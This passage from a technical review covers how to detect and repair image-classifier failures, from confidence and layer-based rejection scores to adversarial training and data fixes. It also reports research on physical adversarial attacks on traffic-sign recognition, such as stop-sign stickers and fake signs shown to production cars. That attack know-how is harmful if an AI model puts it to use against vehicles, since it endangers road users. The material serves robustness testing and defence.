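CANARY merges its signals into one score with one threshold, whereas *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, each with its own threshold. Its system accepts an answer only if the image looks familiar enough by one score and the answer looks reliable enough by the other, usually confidence. A detector designed for unfamiliar images therefore doesn't also have to rank errors on familiar ones.

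To judge such a system, they use an F1 score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, with every accepted out-of-distribution image counting as wrong. Recall is the number of correct accepted answers divided by the number of in-distribution images. The F1 score is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct accepted}}{\text{all accepted} + \text{all in-distribution}}$$

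For example, a system might receive 90 in-distribution images and 10 out-of-distribution ones. With a threshold on confidence alone, it accepts 79 images, of which 70 are classified correctly, 4 are misclassified and 5 are out-of-distribution. Its F1 score is 140/(79 + 90) = 0.828. Adding a threshold on a second score removes 4 of the out-of-distribution images and 1 correctly classified image. The system now accepts 74 images, 69 of them classified correctly, and its F1 score rises to 138/(74 + 90) = 0.841.

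F1 rises by only 0.013, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 9 in 79 (11.4%) to 5 in 74 (6.8%). This error share is more useful than F1 for a safety decision. F1 also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. With 100 of them instead of 10, accepted at the same rates, the second score would raise F1 from 0.654 to 0.798.

### How much the second score helps

Li and colleagues report the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set. This score can't be lower than the best score from confidence alone, because a low enough second threshold rejects nothing, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

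They combined confidence with more than a dozen other scores and tested them on "near" and "far" out-of-distribution images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the near images came from similar photograph collections, and the far ones included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The best F1 score (multiplied by 100) rose from 67.42 to 67.67 on the near images and from 57.03 to 59.16 on the far ones.

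The risk-coverage curve shows the same pattern. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, adding a Mahalanobis score cut the area under the curve by 21% with images very different from the training data, but by only 6% with similar ones. The added score would probably help less with foreign road signs, since they resemble the signs in the training data.

Operators have to set the rejection thresholds before seeing the inputs. To try this, Li and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them on handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which limits unusually large activations.

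| Thresholds chosen on | Confidence only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| The test images themselves | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still worked best, but the realistic result was about six points below the ideal one. Choosing thresholds on the test images therefore makes a detector look considerably better than it would be in operation.

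### One score for three kinds of bad input

An operator doesn't know in advance whether the next bad input will be a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong, an unfamiliar image or an adversarial example. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested one score, MACS, on all three.

MACS looks at how the network reaches its answer, layer by layer. At each chosen layer, it compresses the activations and sorts them into clusters. From the training images in each cluster, it estimates how probable each class is at that layer. These estimates form a table with one row per class and one column per layer. MACS compares this table with the average table for training images that the network correctly and confidently assigned to the predicted class. If the network classifies an image as "dog" but the image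 resembled cats through most of the layers, its table will match poorly and its score will be low.

Capelli and colleagues tested VGG16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. MACS was slightly worse than confidence at detecting ordinary errors, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.87 on VGG16, and 0.87 compared with 0.90 on ViT-B/16. The two scores were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, except that MACS did better on photographs of places with ViT-B/16, at 0.88 compared with 0.84.

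The methods differed much more on the adversarial examples. The table gives each method's AUROC range across both networks. It also includes feature squeezing, which filters an image and checks whether the output changes, and a Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers.

| Score | DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner | PGD and BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.93–0.96 | 0.50–0.56 |
| MACS | 0.90–0.95 | 0.78–0.87 |
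| Feature squeezing | 0.89–0.97 | 0.81–0.91 |
| Mahalanobis, fitted on other attacks | 0.54–0.97 | 0.70–0.98 |

The difference again comes from when each attack stops. In Capelli and colleagues' experiments, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stopped just beyond the decision boundary, while PGD and the similar BIM attack continued until the network assigned high confidence to the wrong class.

Feature squeezing matched or beat MACS on several attacks, but it took roughly 200 to 300 times as long as the classifier. MACS added about one to three times the classifier's running time.

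The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector needs examples of bad inputs to learn how much weight to give each layer. On ViT-B/16, its AUROC for detecting photographs of places was 0.99 when the examples came from the same collection as those photographs, but 0.03 when the examples were images of house numbers. At 0.03, the detector almost always ranked the unfamiliar photographs as more trustworthy than the familiar images. Its AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which examples it learned from.

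Capelli and colleagues also set a threshold for each score that accepted 95% of correctly classified ordinary images, then counted how many inputs that should be rejected still passed. On ViT-B/16, confidence accepted 71% of the PGD images and 57% of the misclassified ordinary images, while MACS accepted 53% and 55%. MACS is better overall, but at this threshold it still accepts more than half of each group.

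### Attackers who know the detector

The attacks in that comparison were designed to fool the classifier, without regard to the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors may appear effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the search. It recommends attacking each detector directly with several methods, because a single attack may miss an image that would fool both the classifier and the detector.

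Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on what rejection can achieve. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε for some image. This means that it classifies the original correctly and, for every version within ε, either gives the correct class or rejects it. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

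1. Give the altered image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer for it must be correct. The search would take far too long for a real network, but the argument shows that robust detection at ε implies robust classification at ε/2. Tramèr also proved the converse, again with an impractical search. The option to reject therefore roughly doubles the ε at which robustness is possible.

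This gives a quick plausibility check. A claim that a detector is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, but the best known result at the time was about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them, the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

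Rejection is also unsuitable for unaltered inputs near the decision boundary, because an undefended network could end up rejecting almost every input. A system facing deliberate attacks needs a more robust classifier, with rejection added to it.

### Which score detects which failure

Whether a score can detect a confident error depends on whether the features look unusual for the predicted class. If they look typical, none of the scores tested here is reliable, and labelling random samples is the only way to learn how common such errors are. The entries below assume that nobody is trying to evade the score. "Untested" means that the comparisons above did not measure that case separately.

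| Input | Confidence | Mahalanobis or nearest neighbour | CANARY | MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant error | Usually | Less reliably | Usually | Slightly less reliably than confidence |
| Confident error, features unusual for the predicted class | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Untested |
| Confident error, features typical of the predicted class | No | No | No | Untested |
| Unfamiliar image, very different from the training data | Often | Adds clearly to confidence | Untested | Often |
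| Unfamiliar image, similar to the training data | Sometimes | Adds little to confidence | Untested | Untested |
| Adversarial example just beyond the boundary | Usually | Varies with the examples used for fitting | Untested | Usually |
| Adversarial example with high confidence | No | Varies with the examples used for fitting | Untested | Often |

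## Diagnosing a failure and choosing a repair

Rejecting an input can stop one wrong answer from doing harm, but it doesn't change the classifier, which will probably misclassify similar inputs. Before changing the classifier, engineers need to find out why it failed. More training images won't help if the recorded label was wrong, and a defence against tiny perturbations probably won't help a network classify an unfamiliar sign.

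### Five checks on a failed input

1. Ask two or three people to label the image without seeing the recorded label or the classifier's answer. If they agree with the classifier, the recorded label is wrong. If they disagree with one another, the image is ambiguous. If they choose "none of the classes", the classifier had no right answer to give.
2. Estimate the smallest change that corrects the error, by running an attack aimed at the true class. If it is within ε, the image is a near-boundary error.
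3. Look at the training images nearest to it in the network's features, and search the training data separately for images that look similar to a person. If that search finds nothing, the data have a gap. If the nearest images all belong to the predicted class and share an irrelevant feature, such as a background, the network may be relying on a misleading cue. If they show the true class under the wrong label, the training labels need correcting.
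4. Note the confidence. It doesn't identify the cause, but it shows whether a rejection threshold could have caught the error.
5. Train several copies of the network on the same data from different random starting weights, and count how many make the same error. If only a few do, the error is largely an accident of one training run. If nearly all do, the cause is probably in the data or the network design.

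The distance in step 2 means little by itself. In the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Tao and colleagues tested, every error had a perturbation within 8/255 that corrected it. The tester should therefore choose a small ε or compare the distance with the distances for the network's other errors.

Step 5 works best when the copies are fully independent, because copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network will share any mistakes it learned.

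### Three road signs

Suppose a sign classifier fails on three photographs, and the tester sets ε at 1/255 under the L-infinity norm. The cases are invented.

| Check | Blurred 50 sign | Yellow warning sign | Clear 80 sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | 50 | General warning | 30 |
| Classifier's answer | 60 | Priority road | 80 |
| People's label | 50 | General warning | 80 |
| Smallest change to the recorded label | 0.2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
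| Ten nearest training images | Six 60s, four 50s | Ten priority-road signs | Ten 80s |
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Copies giving the same answer | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The misclassification of the blurred 50 sign is a near-boundary error. The network gives nearly equal scores to two similar signs, and most of its copies classify the image correctly. Averaging the outputs of several copies would probably correct the error.

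The yellow warning sign is a confident outlier. Some countries use yellow backgrounds for warning signs, but every warning sign in this training set is white, and the only yellow signs are priority-road signs. All ten copies have learned the same color cue. The sign is also unlike the training data because it is a new physical form of a familiar category.

The classifier is right about the clear 80, which has the wrong label. Apart from the people's label, the results for this image look almost the same as those for the yellow sign: high confidence, a large distance and complete agreement among the copies. An engineer who skipped step 1 might collect hundreds of 30 signs to correct an error that doesn't exist.

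If a classifier mislabels an image with 0.99 confidence but a change of only 0.3/255 corrects the label, that is a reason to check whether somebody tampered with the image. If so, the unaltered original is the boundary case that needs repair.

### Adversarial training

The usual repair for boundary cases is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within ε of each image:

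$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

An attack, usually PGD, estimates the inner maximum. For each batch, the software attacks the network, computes the loss on the altered images under their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. It then attacks the next batch from scratch, because the adjusted network has different weak points.

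Point A from the three-point example shows the difference. Its score is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. Ordinary training can cut this loss to 0.007 by multiplying the weights by ten, which doesn't move the boundary. An L2 attack of size 0.2 lowers the score by 0.2 times the length of the weight vector, which is 5 with the original weights and 50 with the larger ones. With the original weights, the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. With the larger weights, the score falls from 5 to −5 and the loss is 5.0. Under the attack, then, multiplying the weights raises the loss. To get a low loss on A, training has to move the boundary more than 0.2 away from A.

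This takes much more computation. With a ten-step attack, each batch needs eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Testing is slow too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates robustness on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images because generating one adversarial example takes dozens of passes.

The repair also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, an ordinary network of exactly the same design had a published accuracy.

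| Dataset and perturbation limit | Networks | Mean loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 |

Some of the robust networks had extra training data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy. The loss varies widely, and one ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Bunzel points out that papers on robust networks rarely report the ordinary counterpart's accuracy, so someone choosing a network can't tell whether one with 84% accuracy has lost two points or ten.

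The average also doesn't show how many individual answers change. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. The adversarially trained network corrected 2,140 of the ordinary network's errors but misclassified 5,002 images that the ordinary network had classified correctly. This would be a bad trade for a sign classifier that nobody is likely to attack, but it may be worth making if attackers are a realistic threat, since an undefended network can lose nearly all its accuracy under attack.

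### Repairs for confident errors

The obvious repair for the yellow warning sign is to collect more photographs of yellow warning signs. The photographs should vary in everything except the feature that caused the failure. If they all come from one snowy town, the network may learn to associate snow with warning signs. Yellow priority-road signs should stay in the training data so that the network has to use shape and symbol to separate the two classes.

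A few new images may have little influence among thousands of old ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) evaluates two methods, GroupDRO and BPA, that change how strongly each group of images influences training so that common groups don't dominate. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst group, much as adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst perturbation. But engineers have to name the groups before training with GroupDRO, so it can only protect yellow signs once somebody has noticed that they are a problem.

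Engineers can also weaken the misleading cue directly, for example by recolouring some white warning signs yellow and some priority-road signs white without changing their labels. They may not need to retrain the whole network. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites evidence that networks often learn the relevant features even when they rely more on a misleading one, and that fine-tuning on data without the misleading cue can make them rely more on the relevant features.

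Chen and colleagues tried a repair of this kind with Detect, the tool that changes one feature of a generated face at a time. They fine-tuned only the last layer of a glasses classifier on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated faces. Accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on held-out generated faces and stayed at 99.7% on the original test set. However, the held-out faces came from the same generator as the training faces, and because the split was by image, variants of one face could have been in both the training and held-out sets. Real photographs of the same difficult features would be a harder test.

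If an image belongs to none of the classes, training on more examples of the existing classes can't make the classifier's answer correct. The team can add a class, which requires labelled images and retraining, or let the classifier decline to answer. Declining suits signs too rare to justify a new class. It wouldn't help with the yellow warning sign, because the sign's features look typical of a priority-road sign and rejection scores tend to miss this kind of error.

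### Correcting labels

Changing the label of the clear 80 from 30 to 80 corrects the test result without changing the network. The same mistake may occur in the training data, so the next step is to search it for similar images with the same wrong label.

A network can memorise a wrong training label, and its own predictions then won't reveal the error. Chibane and colleagues describe CleanLab, a method that avoids this problem by training several models on different subsets of the data. For each example, it takes the models that weren't trained on that example and averages the probabilities they assign to its recorded label. It flags labels with a low average for review.

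Such checks can flag rare kinds of image, so people should review the flagged labels instead of automatically deleting every flagged example. Automatic deletion could remove the first few yellow warning signs that engineers add.

### Adversarial training on natural images

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks, including 86 that researchers had trained or designed to be more robust. They found little sign that adversarial training also reduces errors on unfamiliar photographs, which we would expect if both kinds of failure had the same cause.

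A repair can be judged by its effective robustness and its relative robustness. Both measures are needed because a network that is more accurate on the ordinary test set usually does better on new images as well. Suppose networks that score 90% on the ordinary test typically score 76% on new photographs, and those that score 80% typically score 62%. Repairing a network that scores 90% and 76% changes its scores to 80% and 70%. Its effective robustness is +8 points, because networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 62% on the new photographs. Its relative robustness is −6 points, because it scored 76% on them before the repair. A useful repair needs both numbers to be positive.

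On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set modelled on the original one, effective robustness was almost unrelated to resistance to PGD attacks, with a correlation of −0.05. On three other collections, adversarial training did make a difference:

| New images | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of neighbouring video frames | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst of neighbouring video frames | +4.9 | −0.7 |
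| ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions | +22.7 | +5.7 |

The video results are averages, and the ImageNet-R result is for the best of the adversarially trained networks. Neighbouring video frames differ only slightly, so it makes sense that a network trained to withstand small changes classifies them more consistently. The adversarially trained network was still less accurate than the ordinary one on the worst frames. The ImageNet-R result is stronger evidence against a clean separation, because the adversarially trained network improved on the ordinary one even though a painting of a dog differs from a photograph by far more than any ε used in adversarial training.

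Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on a misleading cue. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, especially after training with L2 perturbations.

For example, suppose a linear classifier can use a sign's shape alone, with weights (1, 0), or its shape and background equally, with weights (0.5, 0.5). If both features equal 1, both choices give a score of 1. An L2 attack of size 0.2 lowers the score by 0.20 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, because the attacker has to spread the change over two features. Using the background therefore makes the classifier harder to attack. Under the L-infinity norm, the attack lowers both scores by 0.2, so the background offers no advantage unless its values are larger. A background feature with the value 3 produces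 a score of 1 by itself with a weight of 1/3, and the attack then lowers the score by 0.07.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes conditions under which the effect reverses. In its analysis, L-infinity perturbations could reduce reliance on a cue that was only moderately correlated with the class, or one that was harder to detect than the relevant feature. If the cue was strongly correlated and easier to detect, perturbations under either norm could increase reliance on it. Yellow is easy to detect and, in the invented training set, always means priority road, so adversarial training might make that failure worse. The analysis covers linear classifiers on synthetic data, so it justifies testing for the problem but doesn't firmly predict it.

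Other recent results are mixed. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports the benefit in its title, but for recordings instead of images. In *Natural Jammers*, the robust ResNet-50 corrected 2,140 of the ordinary network's errors on unaltered photographs, but this is weak evidence of transfer. The ordinary network's mean confidence on those errors was only 0.52, so confident outliers were probably a minority. Some of the corrections may also reflect the kind of disagreement that would occur between two ordinary networks.

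In the same study, cropping 2% from the edges of every image and enlarging the rest to the original size moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group that only the robust network classified correctly, and moved 873 others in. A small crop that corrects one failed image therefore does not repair the classifier, because it can cause as many errors on other images.

For signs in bad weather, training on the weather itself seems more promising. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps adversarial training's focus on worst cases but replaces the small perturbation with a learned model of natural variation, such as one that adds snow to a picture. The classifier then trains on difficult versions that this model produces. On street signs in snow, rain and haze, classifiers trained this way performed better in the more severe conditions.

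### More data and small perturbations

More varied training data is a better-supported repair for unfamiliar images. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that the best networks trained on much larger collections gained one to two points in effective robustness, though one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Later networks trained on billions of images scored far higher on ImageNet-A.

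It is much less clear that extra data protects against small perturbations. Taori and colleagues cite studies in which self-training, where a network labels additional images for its own training, improved adversarial robustness. Those studies combined the extra images with robust training, so they don't show that the images alone would have helped. One self-trained network was accurate and unusually consistent on neighbouring video frames, with effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two collections. This is evidence of robustness to small natural changes, but it doesn't show robustness to an attacker, who searches for the worst change.

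A well-known 2018 result is weaker evidence than it may appear that surprising inputs repair both failures. Kim and colleagues, who introduced surprise adequacy, reported that choosing retraining images by surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. They retrained a digit classifier for five more passes through samples of 100 adversarial images. Before retraining, it classified 11.65% of the images from one attack correctly. A sample from the lowest quarter of the surprise range raised this to 15.60%, and a sample from the whole range raised it to 27.69%. The 77.5% is the relative difference between these two retrained accuracies, which are about 12 percentage points apart.

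Every retraining image in that experiment was adversarial, so the result concerns repairing a weakness with examples of the same weakness and doesn't show that unusual natural images help against attacks. Choosing images from the whole range of surprise scores worked best in 13 of 23 settings, but it worked worst with another surprise score and the same attack. The retrained networks were also scored on a fixed set of adversarial images, which included the retraining images, and weren't attacked afresh. This test can't rule out that the boundary moved to other places equally close to the digits.

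Adversarial training can sometimes help with failures that call for data collection, and vice versa, but the evidence is too uneven for a tester to rely on this. It is safer to choose the repair that fits the diagnosis and measure its effect on the other kind of failure.

### Checking the repair

A repair should work on new inputs similar to those that exposed the failure, not just on those same inputs. If engineers collect 400 photographs of yellow warning signs, they can train on 200 and test on 200 from other towns. If the old classifier gets 170 of the test photographs wrong and the new one gets 8 wrong, the repair has worked for yellow warning signs in general, or at least for those in the towns the engineers visited. Splitting the photographs at random would give weaker evidence, because two pictures of the same sign could end up in the training and test sets.

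After adversarial training, the tester has to attack the new network from scratch, because the old adversarial examples exploit the old boundary. The new attack should also differ from the one used in training, because a network can overfit to a particular type of attack (*Does simple trump complex?*, 2025). AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum test.

The remaining checks look for damage elsewhere. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats resistance to PGD and accuracy on familiar objects in new contexts as two separate properties, and a tester should measure both before and after any repair:

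- the share of images that are boundary cases, with the same norm, ε and attack
- the share of confident errors in a fresh random sample, after recalibrating both versions
- accuracy on the classes that the repair is most likely to disturb

For the yellow warning sign, priority road is the class to check after the repair. A network that no longer relies on yellow may misclassify priority road signs that it used to recognise by colour alone.

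Counting the errors a repair corrects and the errors it introduces is more informative than comparing accuracy before and after. Suppose the repaired network corrects 60 errors in a random sample of 10,000 images and introduces 40 new ones, a net gain of 20 images. If each of the 100 changes had been equally likely to be a correction or a new error, the two counts would typically differ by about 10, so a gain of 20 is only modest evidence of an overall improvement. The 40 new errors also need the same diagnosis as the original failure, because a few dangerous ones could outweigh the gain.

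Retraining changes some answers even if the data stay the same. To measure this effect, engineers can train another copy on the old data with new random starting weights and count how many answers change. If that copy also corrects about 60 errors and introduces about 40, the overall gain can't be credited to the new photographs, though results on the held-back yellow signs can still show that the repair fixed the failure it targeted. Engineers also have to reset any rejection threshold, since the same confidence score may correspond to a different error rate after the repair.

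## Testing perception in automated driving

The road signs in the earlier examples reached the classifier as single cropped images. In a car, software must first find the sign in a camera image that also shows trees, shopfronts and other traffic. The camera records the same sign in dozens more frames. Many automated vehicles combine the camera with radar or with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The results go to planning software, which chooses a path and speed. These stages can correct a classifier's error, but they can also fail even when the classifier is right.

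### From a classifier to a vehicle

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score, and discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. It can therefore miss an object or report one that isn't there. A pedestrian who gets no box has no label or score, so the term "confident outlier" doesn't fit. Detectors also have boundary cases, but these depend on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian scores 0.52, a tiny change to the image can remove the pedestrian from the list, whereas the same change would not do so if the threshold were 0.3.

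Voting across video frames can correct errors that appear in only some frames. Suppose a classifier misreads every sign in 10% of frames, and the car accepts a label once it appears in three of five frames. If the errors are independent, the car accepts a wrong label less than 1% of the time. If the classifier instead misreads the same 10% of signs in every frame, voting doesn't help, and the car still gets 10% of signs wrong. Errors near the decision boundary probably come and go as the distance and light change, so voting should remove many of them. An input misclassified with high confidence is more likely to keep its wrong label, as the blue roadside board in the Indian video could have.

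Adding sensors other than cameras helps with only some errors. Radar is unaffected by a pattern printed on a speed limit sign, but it can't read the sign. Lidar should be better at detecting a white trailer that blends into the sky in a camera image.

A perception error matters only if it changes how the car drives. Mistaking a van for a small lorry may not change the car's path. Recognising a flooded road doesn't help if the planner still routes the car through it.

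### Five levels of driving corner cases

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) sort unusual driving situations into five levels in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*. They order the levels by how complex they expect detection to be, starting with the simplest.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image signal | A leaf on the windscreen, glare at the end of a tunnel |
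| Domain | The general surroundings | Heavy snow, traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A single object | A bear in a residential street, a person with a wheeled walker |
| Scene | The number or place of familiar objects | A demonstration, a fallen tree on the road |
| Scenario | The course of events over several frames | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

The scenario level has three subtypes. Risky scenarios, such as overtaking a cyclist, are familiar but could end in a collision. Novel scenarios, such as joining a freeway for the first time, are new but harmless. Anomalous scenarios, like the person behind the trailer, are both new and dangerous.

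These levels don't cover boundary cases, because they describe the scene and the camera, while a boundary case depends on where a particular network's decision boundary lies. Even the pixel level doesn't fit, because it covers changes that nobody chose to mislead the classifier, such as a dead pixel or a leaf. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the levels to radar and lidar. It also fills this gap by adding a "method layer" for corner cases that come from the learning method or the distribution of the data, including adversarial examples.

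Confident outliers can occur at any level that involves recognising something. The blue board would be an object-level case, and a snow-covered sign a domain-level one. But an input's level doesn't show whether the classifier fails on it. A network trained on plenty of snow may read the snow-covered sign correctly. Another may confidently misread a clean sign on a sunny day, even though that input doesn't belong to any of the levels.

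Schmidt and colleagues map the levels onto their own two types: pixel and domain cases are covariate corner cases (unfamiliar appearance), and object cases are semantic ones (unfamiliar content). A familiar object in an odd place is a corner case only if the network's output depends on location. Scenario cases partly fall outside perception. For example, a child hidden behind a parked car is not in the image, so the vehicle should drive slowly in case one is there.

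The levels are most useful to testers as a checklist for collecting images. Testers still have to measure the high-confidence errors in each group of images and search separately for small perturbations that make the classifier fail.

### Stickers on stop signs

The best-known tests of boundary cases on the road put the change on the sign itself. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes how to design stickers that make a classifier read a US stop sign as a speed limit. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail once the camera moves. The method therefore looks for a single pattern δ that works across many photographs $x_i$, taken at different distances and angles and in different light:

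$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + E_i\big[J(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*)\big]$$

The mask $M$ confines the pattern to the sticker area, and $T_i$ tilts and scales it to match the sign in photograph $i$. $J$ is the loss for the attacker's chosen class $y^*$, and NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

The experimenters attacked one classifier trained on US signs and another trained on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones. They photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed some of them from a car travelling at up to 20 mph. The table gives the share of images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class, counting only positions from which it classified the unaltered sign correctly.

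| Change to the stop sign | Training signs | Stationary photographs | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with a faint pattern | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The unaltered signs nearly meet the definition of a boundary case, since the classifier labels them correctly but fails after a limited change. However, the change is limited in area and shape, and pixel values within the stickers can change by a large amount. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 would rule out black and white stickers, so a classifier that does well under that limit could still misclassify the signs with stickers.

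A confidence threshold would have protected the US classifier much better than the other one. With the art stickers, the US classifier's confidence in the wrong class never exceeded 0.79, so a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected all 15 photographs. The other classifier misread 12 photographs as the chosen speed limit, 10 of them with confidence above 0.8.

These experiments cropped the sign from each frame before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that attackers face a separate obstacle when the system must also locate the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites that result and proposes putting a sticker with small dots on the camera instead of on the sign.

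*Rogue Signs* (2018) tested printed signs with a detector and a classifier working together as a car approached at about 10 mph. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 95.74% of the frames in which the detector found an altered traffic sign, and in 56.60% of those in which it found a sign made from a logo. These percentages leave out frames in which the detector found nothing, so they may overstate the effect on a car. In the logo test, the attack makes the classifier label an unfamiliar object as a traffic sign. An ordinary logo can't be a boundary case because it has no correct traffic-sign class.

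### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving. Later tests show that the result depends heavily on the car and the attacker's goal.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding signs, including the sticker method above, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Because they had no access to the cars' networks, they designed the stickers on two public detectors and checked whether the effect carried over to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign (stop or 25 mph), method and public detector. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop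 sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over from one network to another.

The test included only three runs for each combination. An attack that fails in all three independent runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The test also took place on a sunny rooftop car park at 5 mph, a speed that gives a car more time to detect a sign than it would have on a road.

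Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for as little as one second, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once. If there are $n$ independent moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, then

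$$P(\text{hidden}) = p^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, the first probability is 3.1% and the second is 96.9%. Real video frames aren't independent, so the gap may be smaller, but a frame-by-frame success rate of 50% is still a poor predictor of either outcome. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

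False signs have indeed worked better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests of fake 5 km/h and children-crossing signs on production cars. The experimenters drove past each sign ten times, and the cars displayed the fake sign on 97% of all passes. The cars, signs and attack all differ from those in the earlier study, so memory may explain only part of the difference.

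The 6.67% success rate describes how whole vehicles responded to patterns designed for other networks, so the cars' classifiers may still have many boundary cases. With access to the network, the manufacturer can attack it directly and will probably find many more. Both results are useful, but a low success rate on the road can't replace a robustness test of the classifier, because an attacker may later find a pattern that transfers better.

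### Unfamiliar roads, fog and lost cargo

Researchers have also built datasets of unusual objects on roads. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites several of them. Lost and Found contains small hazards on the road, such as lost cargo. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test whether a network can mark the pixels of unknown objects, and CODA tests object detectors on real road scenes. These datasets mostly measure whether software detects that something is unfamiliar. A tester looking for confident outliers also has to record which label the network gives the object and with what confidence.

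Schmidt and colleagues tested two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, on unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar surroundings. Both networks assign a class and an uncertainty to every pixel, and both were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather. To detect unfamiliar surroundings, the team either fitted a Gaussian mixture to U3HS's internal features to estimate the density of the training data, or averaged a network's uncertainty over all the pixels. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary Cityscapes images from other images.

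| Other images | Feature density | Mean uncertainty, U3HS | Mean uncertainty, Prior2Former |
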